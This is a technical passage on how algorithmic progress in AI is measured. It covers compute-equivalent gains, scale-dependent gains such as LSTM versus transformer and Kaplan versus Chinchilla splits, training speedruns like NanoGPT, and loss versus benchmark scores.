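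Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used it for techniques that improve a finished model, such as prompting it to reason step by step or teaching it to use a search engine. They defined the gain as the factor by which training compute would have to grow for a model without the technique to do as well as one with it.

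Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the technique's gain, measured in training compute. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model made 100 attempts at each maths problem, and a second model, the verifier, chose the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26×. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5×, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. But some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model, and the verifier increased it about 200-fold.

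These gains apply to particular tests. If larger models hardly do better on a test, any technique that raises the score looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. For Google's maths model Minerva, extra training on scientific text plus a majority vote among its answers had an estimated gain of 1,200,000× on one maths test and 12× on a test of general scientific knowledge. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They also suspected that combining techniques would give much less than the product of their individual gains, but had too little data to check.

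Epoch AI's more recent *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Roughly half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from reasoning training and half from longer reasoning when answering.

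The measured gain from a scaffold, the software that lets a model take actions and use tools, depends heavily on the baseline. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 10× for one scaffold over basic prompting on a programming test. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that two specialised commercial scaffolds did no better than METR's default ones, one of which simply has the model act, look at the result and act again.

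None of these studies gives a yearly rate. Epoch AI says that no one can work out a reliable trend because developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining.

### What a sum of components leaves out

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also estimates total progress by combining the gains from individual innovations. It multiplies the measured 7.9× by rough figures from the literature of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers. The result is about 76×, roughly 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. Gains that grow with compute could explain much of this gap. The estimate also assumes that the gains from the literature multiply with the others, which the paper's own ablations give reason to doubt.

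The literature figures are uncertain because these components are hard to ablate. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, which is difficult to set up and measure in a very small model. The 2× figure for mixture-of-experts may be far too low. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. Changing the tokenizer or the text changes what the loss means, so a fixed loss target no longer works. The 3× figure for data reflects the spread among most older web datasets in one large comparison, whose creators claimed a 10× gain for their own new dataset. Patel and Han's 12× figure for data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also suggests that 3× is too low.

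Some changes matter without saving any operations. FlashAttention, which runs the same calculation faster on a chip, cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, but its measured gain was 1× (no saving). Small ablations also show little benefit from changes that mainly keep large training runs stable.

Outside researchers can't ablate methods that companies keep secret. An observational estimate can include the effect of these methods if the compute and performance of the companies' models are known. The sum of gains measured in ablations could therefore be smaller than an observational estimate even if both were accurate.

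## Gains that depend on scale and on the baseline

A single multiplier fully describes an innovation only if the innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the saving grows with compute, ablations on small models underestimate the saving in a large training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives this as the likely reason why the gains it found at small scale are so much smaller than the 22,000× estimated from published models.

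### The gain as a function of compute

The paper treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). When f is constant, a single number describes the gain. Otherwise, a single number means little without a stated compute budget, and it also matters whether that budget is for the old method or the new one.

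The fits from the paper's retraining experiments give the loss above the irreducible part:

LSTM: 39.7 · C^−0.067

Modern Transformer: 86.2 · C^−0.093

Suppose the transformer trains with compute C_T, and let C_L be the compute with which an LSTM matches it. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio gives

C_L/C_T = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) · C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4×10⁻⁶ · C_T^0.388

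Each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.388, or about 2.4. Writing the same ratio in terms of the LSTM's budget gives

C_L/C_T ≈ 2.4×10⁻⁴ · C_L^0.280

which grows only 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase.

| Budget held fixed | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer's | 15× | 220× | 3,250× |
| The LSTM's | 7× | 49× | 340× |

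Both rows describe the same pair of curves. In the top right cell, the target is the loss of a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, and an LSTM would need about 3×10²⁵ FLOP to reach it. In the cell below, the target is the higher loss of an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, which a transformer could reach with about 3×10¹⁹ FLOP.

The two curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, so the LSTM would be the better design below that point. The crossing point is well outside the range of the fits, but it shows how a researcher could reject a good idea after testing it only on very small models.

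The curves for transformers trained with SGD and AdamW, however, are nearly parallel, as are those for the 2017-style and modern transformers. The paper cites work on speech models in which transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, but also several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorts innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. These two categories can't show how quickly a gain grows with compute, and a gain can also shrink before it grows.

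### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

The change in how developers divide compute between parameters and text is one such gain. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow about equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes the earlier advice to experiments on small networks, a parameter count that left out embeddings, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

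To calculate the cost of following Kaplan's rule, the paper assumes that the Chinchilla law correctly predicts the loss of any network, and changes only the split. In terms of total compute, Kaplan's rule is

N = 3.6×10⁻⁶ · C^0.73

D = 4.6×10⁴ · C^0.27

Substituting these into the Chinchilla law, with its exponents rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, gives the reducible loss of a developer who follows Kaplan:

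ℓ = 28,738 · C^−0.248 + 20.3 · C^−0.0756

The first term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the second is the penalty for having too little text. With the best split, the reducible loss is a single power law, and reaching ℓ takes 5.4×10¹⁹ / ℓ^6.5 FLOP. The gain is Kaplan's compute divided by this amount:

M(C) = C · ℓ^6.5 / (5.4×10¹⁹)

The table applies these formulas at four budgets.

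| Training compute | Kaplan's split (parameters, tokens) | Best split (parameters, tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6× |
| 6×10¹⁸ FLOP | 180 million, 5.4 billion | 180 million, 5.5 billion | 1.0× |
| 1.3×10²² FLOP | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18× |

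Kaplan's rule makes small networks too small and large ones too large. The gain is 1 near 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, where the two rules agree, and rises at both smaller and larger budgets. Two straight lines on a logarithmic plot could not produce this pattern, but Kaplan's curve bends because it is a sum of two power laws. At very large budgets, the shortage of text has the largest effect, and the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute.

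These figures fix the budget of the developer who follows Kaplan. If we instead fix the budget of the developer with the best split at 1.3×10²² FLOP, the gain is about 7× rather than 3.7×.

The formula also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but the paper acknowledges that for many models it is unknown whether they did. Gopher clearly does not fit the rule, which gives about 720 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, while DeepMind used 280 billion. The formula gives a gain of 13×, but rebalancing the actual Gopher gives only 3× to 4×, depending on how one rounds the constants.

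### Rebuilding the total for 2023

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combines these results to estimate total progress between 2012 and 2023. It uses a 2023 compute budget of 1.3×10²² FLOP, which lies on a trend of 4.1× growth a year for notable models. It reduces the gains from the small components to account for their overlap.

| Step | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
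|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations treated as scale-independent | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two steps together give 1,309×, so their share of the total is ln 1,309 / ln 3,360, or 88%. The total gain of 3,360× over eleven years is about 2.1× a year. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper's estimate of the total is only about 20×, or 1.3× a year.

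The 3,360× estimate is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× estimate, and it excludes gains from better data and tokenizers. If the paper's rough estimates of 3× and 1.6× for these gains multiplied with the rest, the total would be about 16,000×. That is closer to 22,000×, but the match is less convincing because the 3,360× estimate is sensitive to its assumptions.

One assumption is which model's compute budget to hold fixed. If 1.3×10²² FLOP is the transformer's budget, the published fits give a gain of about 1,400× for the step from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with the best split, close to the paper's 1,309×. If it is the LSTM's budget, which the paper's formal definition of the gain holds fixed, the fits give about 230×, and the total gain falls to roughly 600×, or 1.8× a year.

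The 88% is also based on a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, which makes up most of the 2.6× in the third row. If this gain grows with compute too, as Forethought argues, more than 88% of the progress depends on scale.

### Stretching the curves

The 2023 figures rely on extending the transformer's curve four orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. Epoch AI called this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" in an essay based on an earlier version of the paper, which went up to 10²³ FLOP.

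The 3,250× gain depends on the LSTM's power law still holding at 3×10²⁵ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

When the paper changes the exponent gap by 25%, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The altered curve in this test still matches the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the coefficient is held fixed instead, the total ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is the better guide, because holding the coefficient fixed also changes the predicted losses at budgets where the researchers had measured them.

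The 25% is a scenario rather than a confidence interval. It moves the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065, while the statistical error of the fit is at most 0.001. An error of 0.001 would change the gain by a factor of about 1.4 if the curve still matched the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The researchers expect tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the dataset to cause larger errors, although refitting the curves with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2 had relatively little effect.

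None of these tests can show whether the power laws continue. Epoch AI points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale, so the gap between the two designs could stop widening, or widen faster, somewhere above 10¹⁸ FLOP. The measured difference in exponents is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows over the tested range, but the 3,360× figure is a much weaker result.

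Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations cannot easily explain that improvement, and Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause.

### Growth in compute that looks like progress

Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the modern transformer and had only increased its training compute by 4.1× a year. The published exponents imply that its gain over an LSTM would still have grown by about 1.7× a year. In a scaling law with a date term and the same exponents for every design, the date term would tend to absorb this growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore suggests that the apparently steady pace of algorithmic progress may come more from the steady growth of compute than from a steady supply of new ideas.

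The residual method, which divides capability by training compute T to get algorithmic efficiency A, has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues call the underlying model, capability = A × T, misspecified, and offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

In this model, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Suppose algorithm quality A stays at 100 while compute T rises from 1 to 4 to 16 over three years. Capability rises from 1 to 16 to 256, and dividing by T gives 1, 4 and 16. A researcher using the residual method would report that algorithms had become four times more efficient each year, although they had not changed. The apparent progress would stop once T passed 100.

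Cunningham and colleagues write that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows the misspecification "conclusively". That word seems too strong for a result that depends mainly on one pair of architectures trained at small scale. But one important innovation with a different exponent is enough to make the usual model wrong, and the transformer is the most important innovation in the period.

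Estimates based on benchmark scores make a similar assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues model capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and assume that better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope, k. If progress also makes the line steeper, capability improves more at larger compute budgets. They say that testing this would require measuring how much capability rises at several fixed budgets of very different sizes, and leave that test for future work.

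Forethought compares progress with and without growth in compute, using figures from an earlier version of the LSTM study. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold along the historical compute trend, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought measures both gains over the period from 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. But an LSTM like the one in the study was available in 2012, and measuring from then gives about 11 and 21 months. With either start date, holding compute constant roughly halves the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale.

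If compute had stopped growing, progress would not necessarily have been half as fast. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for different algorithms.

### The same models against different baselines

When gains depend on scale, the choice of reference algorithm can determine whether there is any measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. (Calculating from the rounded exponents and compute growth of 4.1× a year gives 73%.) But the gain over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2× from year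 to year, so the growth rate is 0%.

Both figures correctly describe the same models, which pull further ahead of an LSTM each year but not of a dense transformer. But the 0% against the dense transformer depends on the paper's assumption that the mixture-of-experts gain is the same at every scale. If that gain rises with compute, the models also pull further ahead of dense transformers.

Price indices involve a similar choice. A statistical office can price the same basket of goods every year, or it can update the basket annually and multiply the yearly changes together. For algorithms, a fixed baseline compares every model with, say, an LSTM, while an updated baseline compares each year's method with the previous year's.

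A fixed baseline and one updated every year can give very different gains. Suppose a developer with a budget of 3×10¹⁸ FLOP switches from LSTMs to the modern transformer, then increases compute by 4.1× a year for six years without inventing anything else. According to the published fits, the gain over an LSTM is about 140× at the switch and about 3,700× after the six years. With a baseline updated every year, the switch counts as 140× and each later year as 1×, so the total stays at 140×.

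Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies use an updated baseline. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, the company calculates the year's gain as 10²⁶ / (3×10²⁵), or about 3.3×. Davidson suspects that rumoured gains of 10× a year come from calculations like this.

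The 3.3× figure still includes some benefit from the growth in compute. To remove it, the company would train a model using the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result. If they would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5×. The difference between the two figures is modest because compute has grown only threefold since the baseline, whereas with a fixed baseline it would reflect many years of growth. This difference matters in the debate about whether AI research could accelerate itself, because in that scenario compute would grow much more slowly than algorithms improve.

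An updated baseline can also miss part of an innovation's gain. Davidson imagines that mixture-of-experts gives a gain of 1.1× when developers adopt it and 4× after they have scaled up compute. A yearly comparison records the 1.1× but not the increase to 4×, because by then both the old and the new methods include mixture-of-experts. It counts the increase as a benefit of more compute. That is appropriate for measuring what a year of research contributed, but not for estimating how far behind a developer who still used the old method would be.

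## Training speedruns as controlled measurements

A training speedrun is an open competition to train a model to a set score in the least time. The organiser fixes the dataset, the machine and the target score, and competitors may change almost everything else. They publish their code, so each newcomer starts from the current record. Each new record therefore measures a speedup over the previous one at the same score. Because the target and the kind of machine stay the same, the successive speedups multiply to give the total speedup, which is often not true of speedups measured in separate ablations.

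Speedruns avoid several errors that affect other methods. Researchers don't have to estimate a run's compute from a paper. Competitors all use the same hardware, so the effect of a better algorithm can't be confused with that of a different machine. The method to beat is usually well tuned because dozens of people have already worked on it, although this isn't true of the first baseline. The drawback is that competitors optimise for the exact quantity that sets the record, so a trick that works only for this target counts as much as an improvement that works more generally.

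### The NanoGPT speedrun

The main example for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan founded in 2024. Competitors train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) until its loss on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, falls to 3.28. They use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was a program by Karpathy that took 45 minutes. Competitors may not alter the training or validation text, but they can train on less of it. Jordan reports in *modded nanogpt* that one later version needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in the original run.

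The same code gives a slightly different loss each time it runs because training starts from random values. Competitors therefore have to repeat their run enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

The margins in these speedruns are small. In May 2026, three students at Yale set a record by cutting the time from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). On their own machine, ten runs of the old code averaged a loss of 3.2794, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. Removing 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss to 3.2832, too high to qualify. Their modification brought the loss on the shorter schedule down to 3.2787, which qualifies, but it also slowed each step, which used up about two-thirds of the time saved.

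The reported p-value of 0.0014 appears beside the comparison with the old code, but the published averages and spreads reproduce it only for a test against the target loss of 3.28. Testing whether the new code has a lower loss than the old code gives a p-value of about 0.1. The record is still valid because the rules only require the new code to reach the target and run faster.

These figures imply that the average loss over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.0005, equivalent to four training steps, or 0.2 seconds. If a new record is faster by only a few tenths of a second because of a lower loss, the improvement is therefore hard to distinguish from luck. An improvement that comes from running the same calculation faster is easier to confirm, since times vary less from run to run.

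### How fast the record has fallen

On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lowered the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds, the fastest published time. The yearly rates below are calculated from the published times, and they depend heavily on the period and on whether this last record is included.

| Period | Training time | Speed-up | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
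| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 15× | about 60× |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | 3 minutes to 81.2 seconds | 2.2× | 1.8× |
| May 2024 to October 2026, before Brunborg's record | 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds | 68× | 5.7× |
| May 2024 to October 2026, with it | 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds | 400× | 12× |

The first row mostly measures how outdated the starting program was. METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026, when the run took 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques that competitors took directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, and substantial adaptations of existing work gave another 3.0×. Ideas that originated in the competition gave only 1.6×. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the speed-up came from techniques already known outside the competition.

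The same pattern appears in new competitions. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes one for models that make predictions from tables of data. The record time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold improvement, and the paper reports that the record run also uses 22 times fewer synthetic datasets. Dividing such an improvement by the competition's age would give a very high rate, which would be a poor estimate of how fast the field is moving.

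### Four kinds of gain

The best-known discovery is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and others introduced in the third record. An ordinary optimizer can produce an update to a weight matrix that is large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon makes the update approximately orthogonal, so it has about the same size in every direction. METR classes Muon as a breakthrough, meaning new research that others adopted widely. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have used it. Later refinements have gained much less. For example, a variant called NorMuon cut the time by 0.6%.

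The Yale students' record changed the architecture. In an attention layer, each token collects information from earlier tokens and from itself. The network adds the result to a running representation that already contains the token's own information, so part of the result is redundant. Their method removes some of that part:

y ← y − tanh(α) · ⟨y, v̂⟩ · v̂

Here y is the layer's output for a token, v̂ is the direction of the token's own contribution, and ⟨y, v̂⟩ is the size of y's component in that direction. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and training sets a separate α for each head. An earlier version that always removed the whole component missed the target, with a loss of 3.2816. When α was learned, some heads removed nearly all of the component and others removed less than a tenth.

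Other records changed the software rather than the model. The twelfth adopted FlexAttention, a new tool for programming attention patterns, and METR reports a 30% speed-up from what was essentially a switch to a third-party library. In 2025, upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training, cut the record from 178 to 173.8 seconds.

Brunborg's method moves part of the prediction out of the network. The machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For a given sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The network receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur only one to five times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. But Brunborg says most of the gain comes from more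 ordinary phrases.

Whether this sixfold gain counts as algorithmic progress depends on the purpose of the estimate. It reduces the time needed to predict held-out web text to a given accuracy. But Ho and colleagues excluded models that look up text in a database from their 2024 study. A loss of 3.28 may also no longer indicate the same abilities as it did when the network had to store everything in its parameters.

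### Gundlach's analysis

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach used the records to estimate a rate for the field. He asked Claude to assign each record to a single category, such as architecture or optimizer, and credited that category with the record's entire speed-up. By this method, architecture contributed the most. That category includes changes such as new activation functions and skip connections (shortcuts between layers), but not replacing one kind of network with another.

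Gundlach spot-checked the labels and found them fair, but calls the process subjective. Many records combine several changes, so giving all the credit to one can distort the split. For example, no single label would fit a later record that cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds with a new optimizer, fewer layers, a large table of token sequences, lower-precision arithmetic and other changes.

He also had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, estimate the training operations behind each record. Nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations, and everything else contributed only about 1.1×. This net figure probably understates the gains from software changes. In Brunborg's list of records, the speed-ups from just a few groups whose descriptions mention only software changes multiply to about 1.15× between January 2025 and the spring of 2026. Architectural changes can offset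 such gains by adding steps that take time but few operations, as the Yale students' modification did.

Gundlach spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, which gives 1.61× a year. This assumes the 2024 starting program represents the methods of 2019. METR's finding that competitors mostly imported existing techniques supports that assumption, although Karpathy's program already had modern, efficient software. Whitfill's analysis gives 1.6× to 1.7× a year, but it also draws on the speedrun, so the agreement adds little evidence.

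Gundlach compares his result with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which implies a similar rate of 1.58× a year at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the move from LSTMs to transformers. From 2019 to 2023, the years the two estimates share, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the gap comes from a mixture of tuning to the benchmark, tricks that do not carry over to larger models, and innovations that the experiments missed.

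The rate also excludes gains from better training data, since the competition fixes the dataset. Adding a rough tenfold gain for data and how developers use it raises the estimate to about 2.2× a year. Gundlach cautions that the tenfold figure is based largely on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

### Do the gains hold in larger models?

On the speedrun's medium track, competitors train a network of about 350 million parameters to a loss of 2.92. Most of the improvement on this track came when they scaled up the innovations from the small track. Competitors did this in essentially one step, so Gundlach could not say how much each innovation contributed. The total gains on the two tracks were very similar, though slightly larger for the smaller model.

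Training curves from the competition's repository extend the comparison to 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the size of the small model. The gains again looked similar but slightly smaller. This is good evidence that the techniques, taken together, also help larger networks. The comparison does not test each technique separately, however, and Jordan has said that some of them are unlikely to scale. For example, they could include a learning-rate schedule that suits only one size of network.

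Karpathy replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 for $73 and judged the result by test scores, whereas the speedrun measures loss on FineWeb. Willison quotes him saying that the replication uses many improvements from the speedrun, so some of the gains are useful for more than lowering that loss.

The evidence that speedrun gains carry over to today's frontier models is mostly that developers have adopted the same methods. The developers of Kimi K2 probably wouldn't have used Muon if it had failed at their scale, but their use of it doesn't show that it saved as much compute as in the speedrun. It may have saved less. Muon was among the fastest optimizers in Wen, Hall and colleagues' comparison, and the advantage of the fastest optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew.

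### Tuning to the test

Some records came from changes that would be of little use outside the competition. One saved about a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible token continuations when measuring the validation loss. Another tightened a limit in the attention software to match the documents in FineWeb. Competitors have also tuned the end of training so closely that djdumpling found almost any change to the schedule made the result worse until everything around it was retuned.

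Failure in the competition is therefore weak evidence against an idea. Several newer optimizers keep long running averages that take more than 1,500 steps to become useful, which is longer than the whole run. Training on short passages before long ones made individual steps faster, but each change of length forced the software to recompile its code, and recompiling took more time than the faster steps saved. That delay would not matter in a training run of several weeks. Fixed delays like this take up a larger share of the run as the record time falls, so Gundlach recommends that future comparisons measure operations and the amount of training data needed instead of time.

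Run times are not fully comparable even on the same model of chip. The code that held the record at about 81.8 seconds took 85.9 on eight H100s that the Yale students rented elsewhere. This 5% difference is larger than the gain in nearly all recent records. An older record slowed from 176 to 180.8 seconds when the organisers changed how they timed runs and updated the software, although the training method was the same. Gains can also depend on the chip. One record cut the time from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds partly by moving more of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, which the H100 supports in hardware and its predecessor does not.

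The leaderboard also omits failed attempts. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes for a gain of 0.6 seconds. Omitting failures doesn't make the winning time wrong, but it hides how much effort the record took, and that effort changes over time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months. The drop could reflect a burst of new ideas or a burst of attention to the speedrun.

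AI agents have since made much larger searches possible. In experiments from May 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents make about 10,000 runs on a version of the speedrun that tests optimizers and is scored by the number of training steps. The agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. They were good at tuning and at combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving.

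Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from August, lists 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. The best result came from Anthropic's Fable 5, which reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days. The extra week of searching removed another 9% of the steps. A yearly rate estimated from a speedrun includes such growth in search effort, just as a rate estimated from published records includes growth in the number of models.

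### Formal competitions

DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers launched in 2017, was an earlier and more formal competition similar to speedruns. It ranked entries by the time and cost of training to a fixed accuracy, such as 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Entrants could choose their hardware, so a faster time could come from a better method or from more chips. In 2018, for example, a fast.ai team trained an ImageNet classifier in 18 minutes using 128 graphics chips.

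DAWNBench stopped taking entries in 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. MLPerf's main division fixes the model and the target, and companies compete on hardware and software, so its records are a poor measure of algorithmic progress. Microsoft's Azure recently submitted an entry that trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 8,192 chips. Its engineers had added 1,024 chips with almost no change in the time per step, according to Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*. Comparing entries that use the same chip is more informative, although it mainly isolates the effect of software. NVIDIA reported that its H100 entries in the 2023 round matched or beat those from the previous round, six months earlier.

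DAWNBench's other image task, 94% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, also became a speedrun. In 2024 Jordan reached the target in 3.29 seconds on a single A100 chip, and Muon later reduced this to about 2.6 seconds. His methods took 10.4 seconds to reach 95% and 46.3 seconds to reach 96%, so reaching 96% took 14 times as long as reaching 94%. A speedrun's record describes progress at a single accuracy target.

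AlgoPerf, from the organisation that runs MLPerf, isolates the training algorithm by fixing the model, data and hardware. Entrants supply the optimizer and the rules for tuning it. The same algorithm must work on eight tasks, including speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. The organisers also test it on altered versions of these tasks, which entrants have not seen, so tuning to one target is much less useful than in a speedrun.

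In the first competition, whose results appeared in 2024, Distributed Shampoo won among algorithms that allow some tuning for each task. This optimizer, which is related to Muon, trained about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline from the Adam family. The result compares two algorithms, so it gives no yearly rate, but it suggests that better optimizers alone explain only a small part of the gains in other studies. A schedule-free version of AdamW won among algorithms that must work without tuning for each task. The Yale students tried schedule-free Adam, among other optimizers, but abandoned it because the NanoGPT run was too short for it.

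## Measuring performance by loss or by task scores

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers usually measure performance by either a model's loss on a body of text or its scores on a set of tasks. The best-known estimate based on loss is about 3× a year, while several based on task scores are between 6× and 20×. The choice of measure explains only part of this gap, because the studies also differ in the years they cover and their statistical methods.

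### What loss captures and what it misses

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so researchers can fit a scaling law to small runs. Loss is also a precise measure because it is averaged over every token of a long text. In the NanoGPT speedrun, repeated runs of the same code gave losses with a standard deviation of only 0.0015. Loss can also distinguish between weak models when a hard test cannot. GPT-2 and a much worse model would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but their losses would differ.

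One weakness of loss as a measure is that it depends on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer splits text into longer pieces, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, and its loss per token rises. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.3 with tokens that average 5 bytes. Their losses per byte are 0.50 and 0.46, so the second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

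Loss still depends on the test text after dividing by bytes. A model does better on text that resembles its training data, which is why adding Wikipedia to the training mix lowered perplexity on WikiText so much in the experiment that Ho and colleagues cite. If two models were trained on different text, any test text is likely to favour one of them.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything developers do after pretraining. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3, so the two have the same pretraining loss. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into one number, V3 scores 133 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 140.

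### What task scores capture and what they miss

Task scores are closer than loss to what people want from a model, and they include the effects of post-training. But each test can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to estimate a long-run trend.

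Task scores are also noisy. On a test with 200 questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of compute used to answer can also change the score. Developers may also train on leaked questions, or on material chosen to resemble the test.

A less obvious problem is that equal gains in ability produce unequal gains in score. Suppose better methods lower the loss by 0.1 a year at a fixed training budget, and the old method would need four times the compute for each fall of 0.1. Suppose also that the score on some test follows the S-shaped logistic function σ:

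score = σ(20 × (2.2 − loss))

| Year | Loss | Score | Gain in score over the year | Compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2% | | 1× |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 10 points | 4× |
| 2 | 2.2 | 50% | 38 points | 16× |
| 3 | 2.1 | 88% | 38 points | 64× |
| 4 | 2.0 | 98% | 10 points | 256× |

Progress measured by the score almost quadruples in the second year and falls sharply in the fourth, even though progress measured in compute is 4× every year. A researcher who wants to compare rates therefore has to convert each score into the compute the old method would have needed to reach it.

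The conversion works best in the middle of the curve. In this example, a score that is one point too low at 50% makes the compute estimate too low by 3%. The same error at 98% makes it too low by a factor of 1.4.

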